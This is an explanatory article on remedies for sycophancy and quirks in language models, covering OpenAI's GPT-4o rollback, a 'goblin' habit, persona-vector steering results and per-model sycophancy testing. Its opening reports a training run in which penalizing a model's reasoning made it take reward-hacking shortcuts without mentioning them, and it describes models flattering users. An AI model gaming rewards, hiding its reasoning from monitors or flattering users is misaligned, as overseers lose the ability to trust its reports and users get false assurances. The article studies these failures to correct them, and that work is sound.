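Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that in one training run Google accidentally penalized this reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without properly doing the task. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

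The shortcuts themselves seem to have become more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a 26% rise in solution features that tend to accompany shortcuts. If shortcuts rose by the same amount, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and not part of any production model, but Google uses it to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

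The same thing could happen with flattery. If a developer penalizes phrases such as "what a brilliant question", the assistant may drop the phrases and still tell a user that a bad business plan is ready for investors. The developer could test for this by giving the assistant good and bad plans and checking whether its verdicts differ, however politely it words them.

### What OpenAI changed after each incident

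OpenAI's corrections for GPT-4o's flattery and for the goblins included some that only changed instructions and others that changed a model or its training.

| Correction | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt for GPT-4o | Instructions | The April model's weights |
| Return to the previous GPT-4o | The model in use | Any flattery in the March version |
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | One set of instructions | The goblin habit in other answers |
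| Removing the reward that favoured goblins | Later training | Existing models |
| Filtering creature words from training data | Later training | Existing models |
| Instruction against goblins for GPT-5.5 in Codex | Instructions | GPT-5.5's weights |

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt as a stopgap until the rollback replaced the faulty weights. The rollback reversed every change in the update at once, including the vote reward and the weaker primary reward. OpenAI could therefore use it before knowing which changes had caused the flattery, but also lost the update's improvements.

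GPT-5.5 was harder to replace. Its predecessor also mentioned goblins, and OpenAI would have had to give up a new model over an odd choice of metaphor. The company had also begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it could not prevent the habit from the start. When employees noticed the goblin references while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

This instruction hides the habit. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for anyone who wants it to mention them freely. Hiding the habit may be good enough for an assistant that mentions goblins too often. It would be a poor permanent remedy for flattery, because other companies build products on the same models and write their own instructions.

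For later models, OpenAI addressed both factors that amplification needs. It removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered the training data, which lowered the rate of goblin mentions the next model would start with. The next model could still have copied the habit from unfiltered data after the reward was gone, and the old reward could have brought the habit back if OpenAI had only filtered the data. OpenAI's account doesn't give the rate of goblin mentions for a model trained after both changes, so we can't tell how well they worked.

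OpenAI could filter by word because it knew which words to look for, though it still had to identify "raccoon" and "pigeon" as words to filter and keep most uses of "frog". Flattery is harder to filter this way because it has no distinctive vocabulary, and the same sentence, such as "This is ready to publish", can be flattery about one poem and a fair judgement of another.

### Steering a model's internal activity

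Researchers have tried to reduce flattery by changing a model's internal activity, where the exact words should matter less. They calculate the average difference between the model's activity when it flatters and when it doesn't, sometimes called a persona vector. Subtracting that vector while the model writes should make it less sycophantic.

Yang and colleagues did this to three finished models and had an AI judge rate sycophancy from 0 to 100 in their answers to 20 prompts about misguided beliefs. Sycophancy fell by 11 points in OLMo 3, 6 in SmolLM3 and 5 in Tülu 3, while the answers stayed coherent. With so few prompts, only the fall in OLMo 3 was clearly larger than chance variation. Adding the vector raised sycophancy by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20 in Tülu 3, so in those two models sycophancy was much easier to increase this way than to reduce.

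*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors from a model playing critical roles worked about as well against sycophancy as a vector built from examples of sycophancy, so developers may not need one made specially for the problem. Developers who used the role vectors would need to check that the model still agreed with users who were right.

Subtracting a vector has the same weakness as an instruction, because it leaves the weights unchanged and the tendency returns when the company stops steering. Preventative steering is meant to avoid this by adding the sycophancy vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. If the vector already produces the flattery found in the training examples, the weights need to change less to fit them.

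In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by fine-tuning three small open models on data chosen to make them sycophantic. Without steering, the models scored at least 89% for sycophancy. With the strongest steering tested, they scored 28%, 60% and 76%, so most of the sycophancy still got into the weights of two models. Subtracting the vector while the models generated text brought sycophancy below 6%, but Tang and colleagues did this to the original models, which had never been trained on the sycophantic data. The two results therefore don't show which method is better.

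They also found side effects. After preventative steering against sycophancy, the largest model complied with 59% of the unsafe requests in one test, compared with 42% without steering. Its result didn't change in a second safety test and improved slightly in a third. Each figure comes from a single run, but a company that measured only flattery and general knowledge would have missed the increase in compliance.

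### Why each model needs its own tests

All of these remedies depend on tests that find the conversations in which a particular model gives in to the user. Huang and Cai examined whether a developer could reuse tests from a related model. They took the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 and identified the fifth of their questions on which a user's contrary opinion most changed its verdict. They then made similar lists for other models and counted how many questions matched.

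The list from Tülu 3's own previous stage, its DPO checkpoint, included about 43 of the 48 questions that matter most (90%). A list from a sibling, which another developer had trained from the same base model, included about 24 (50%). Choosing 48 of the 240 questions at random would have included about 10 (20%). So a company that tests its chatbot only on the weak points of a similar one could miss half of its own chatbot's worst cases, even if both models flatter equally often.

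A developer short of time can use the previous checkpoint to decide what to test first, but still has to test the new model. Huang and Cai followed nine training recipes stage by stage. Reinforcement learning after DPO usually changed the pattern little, but the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 acquired most of its pattern at that stage, and SmolLM3 and K2-Horizon acquired theirs in their last stages. None of this work covers training on users' votes, which might move the weak points again. All the questions were in English and had two possible verdicts, so the 90% figure may not hold for open-ended advice.

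### What to do before the cause is known

OpenAI began rolling back its GPT-4o update four days after the update started to reach users, and did not publish an early assessment of the cause until later that week. A company in this position should first run the same flattery tests on the current model and the previous one. If the previous model does better, restoring it will help whether the update created the flattery or strengthened it. If both do equally badly, a rollback would only remove the update's other improvements. A new instruction to the model can reduce the harm in the meantime, but the company should also test the model without it to see how much flattery the instruction is suppressing.

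The company should also keep the old checkpoints, the votes and the reward weights, since it can't compare versions without them. It should leave the votes out of further training until it has made that comparison. Leaving them out has little downside if the votes turn out to be harmless, and if they aren't, it prevents another round of training from multiplying the odds again.

Sycophancy tests before every release are useful whatever the cause, because they can catch both a fault from pretraining and one that the latest votes have strengthened. An agreement penalty or a steering vector is riskier at this stage, because detectors make errors and Tang and colleagues found side effects. New pretraining data can also wait, because it takes months to have any effect, and if the votes caused the flattery, the same reward could bring it back.
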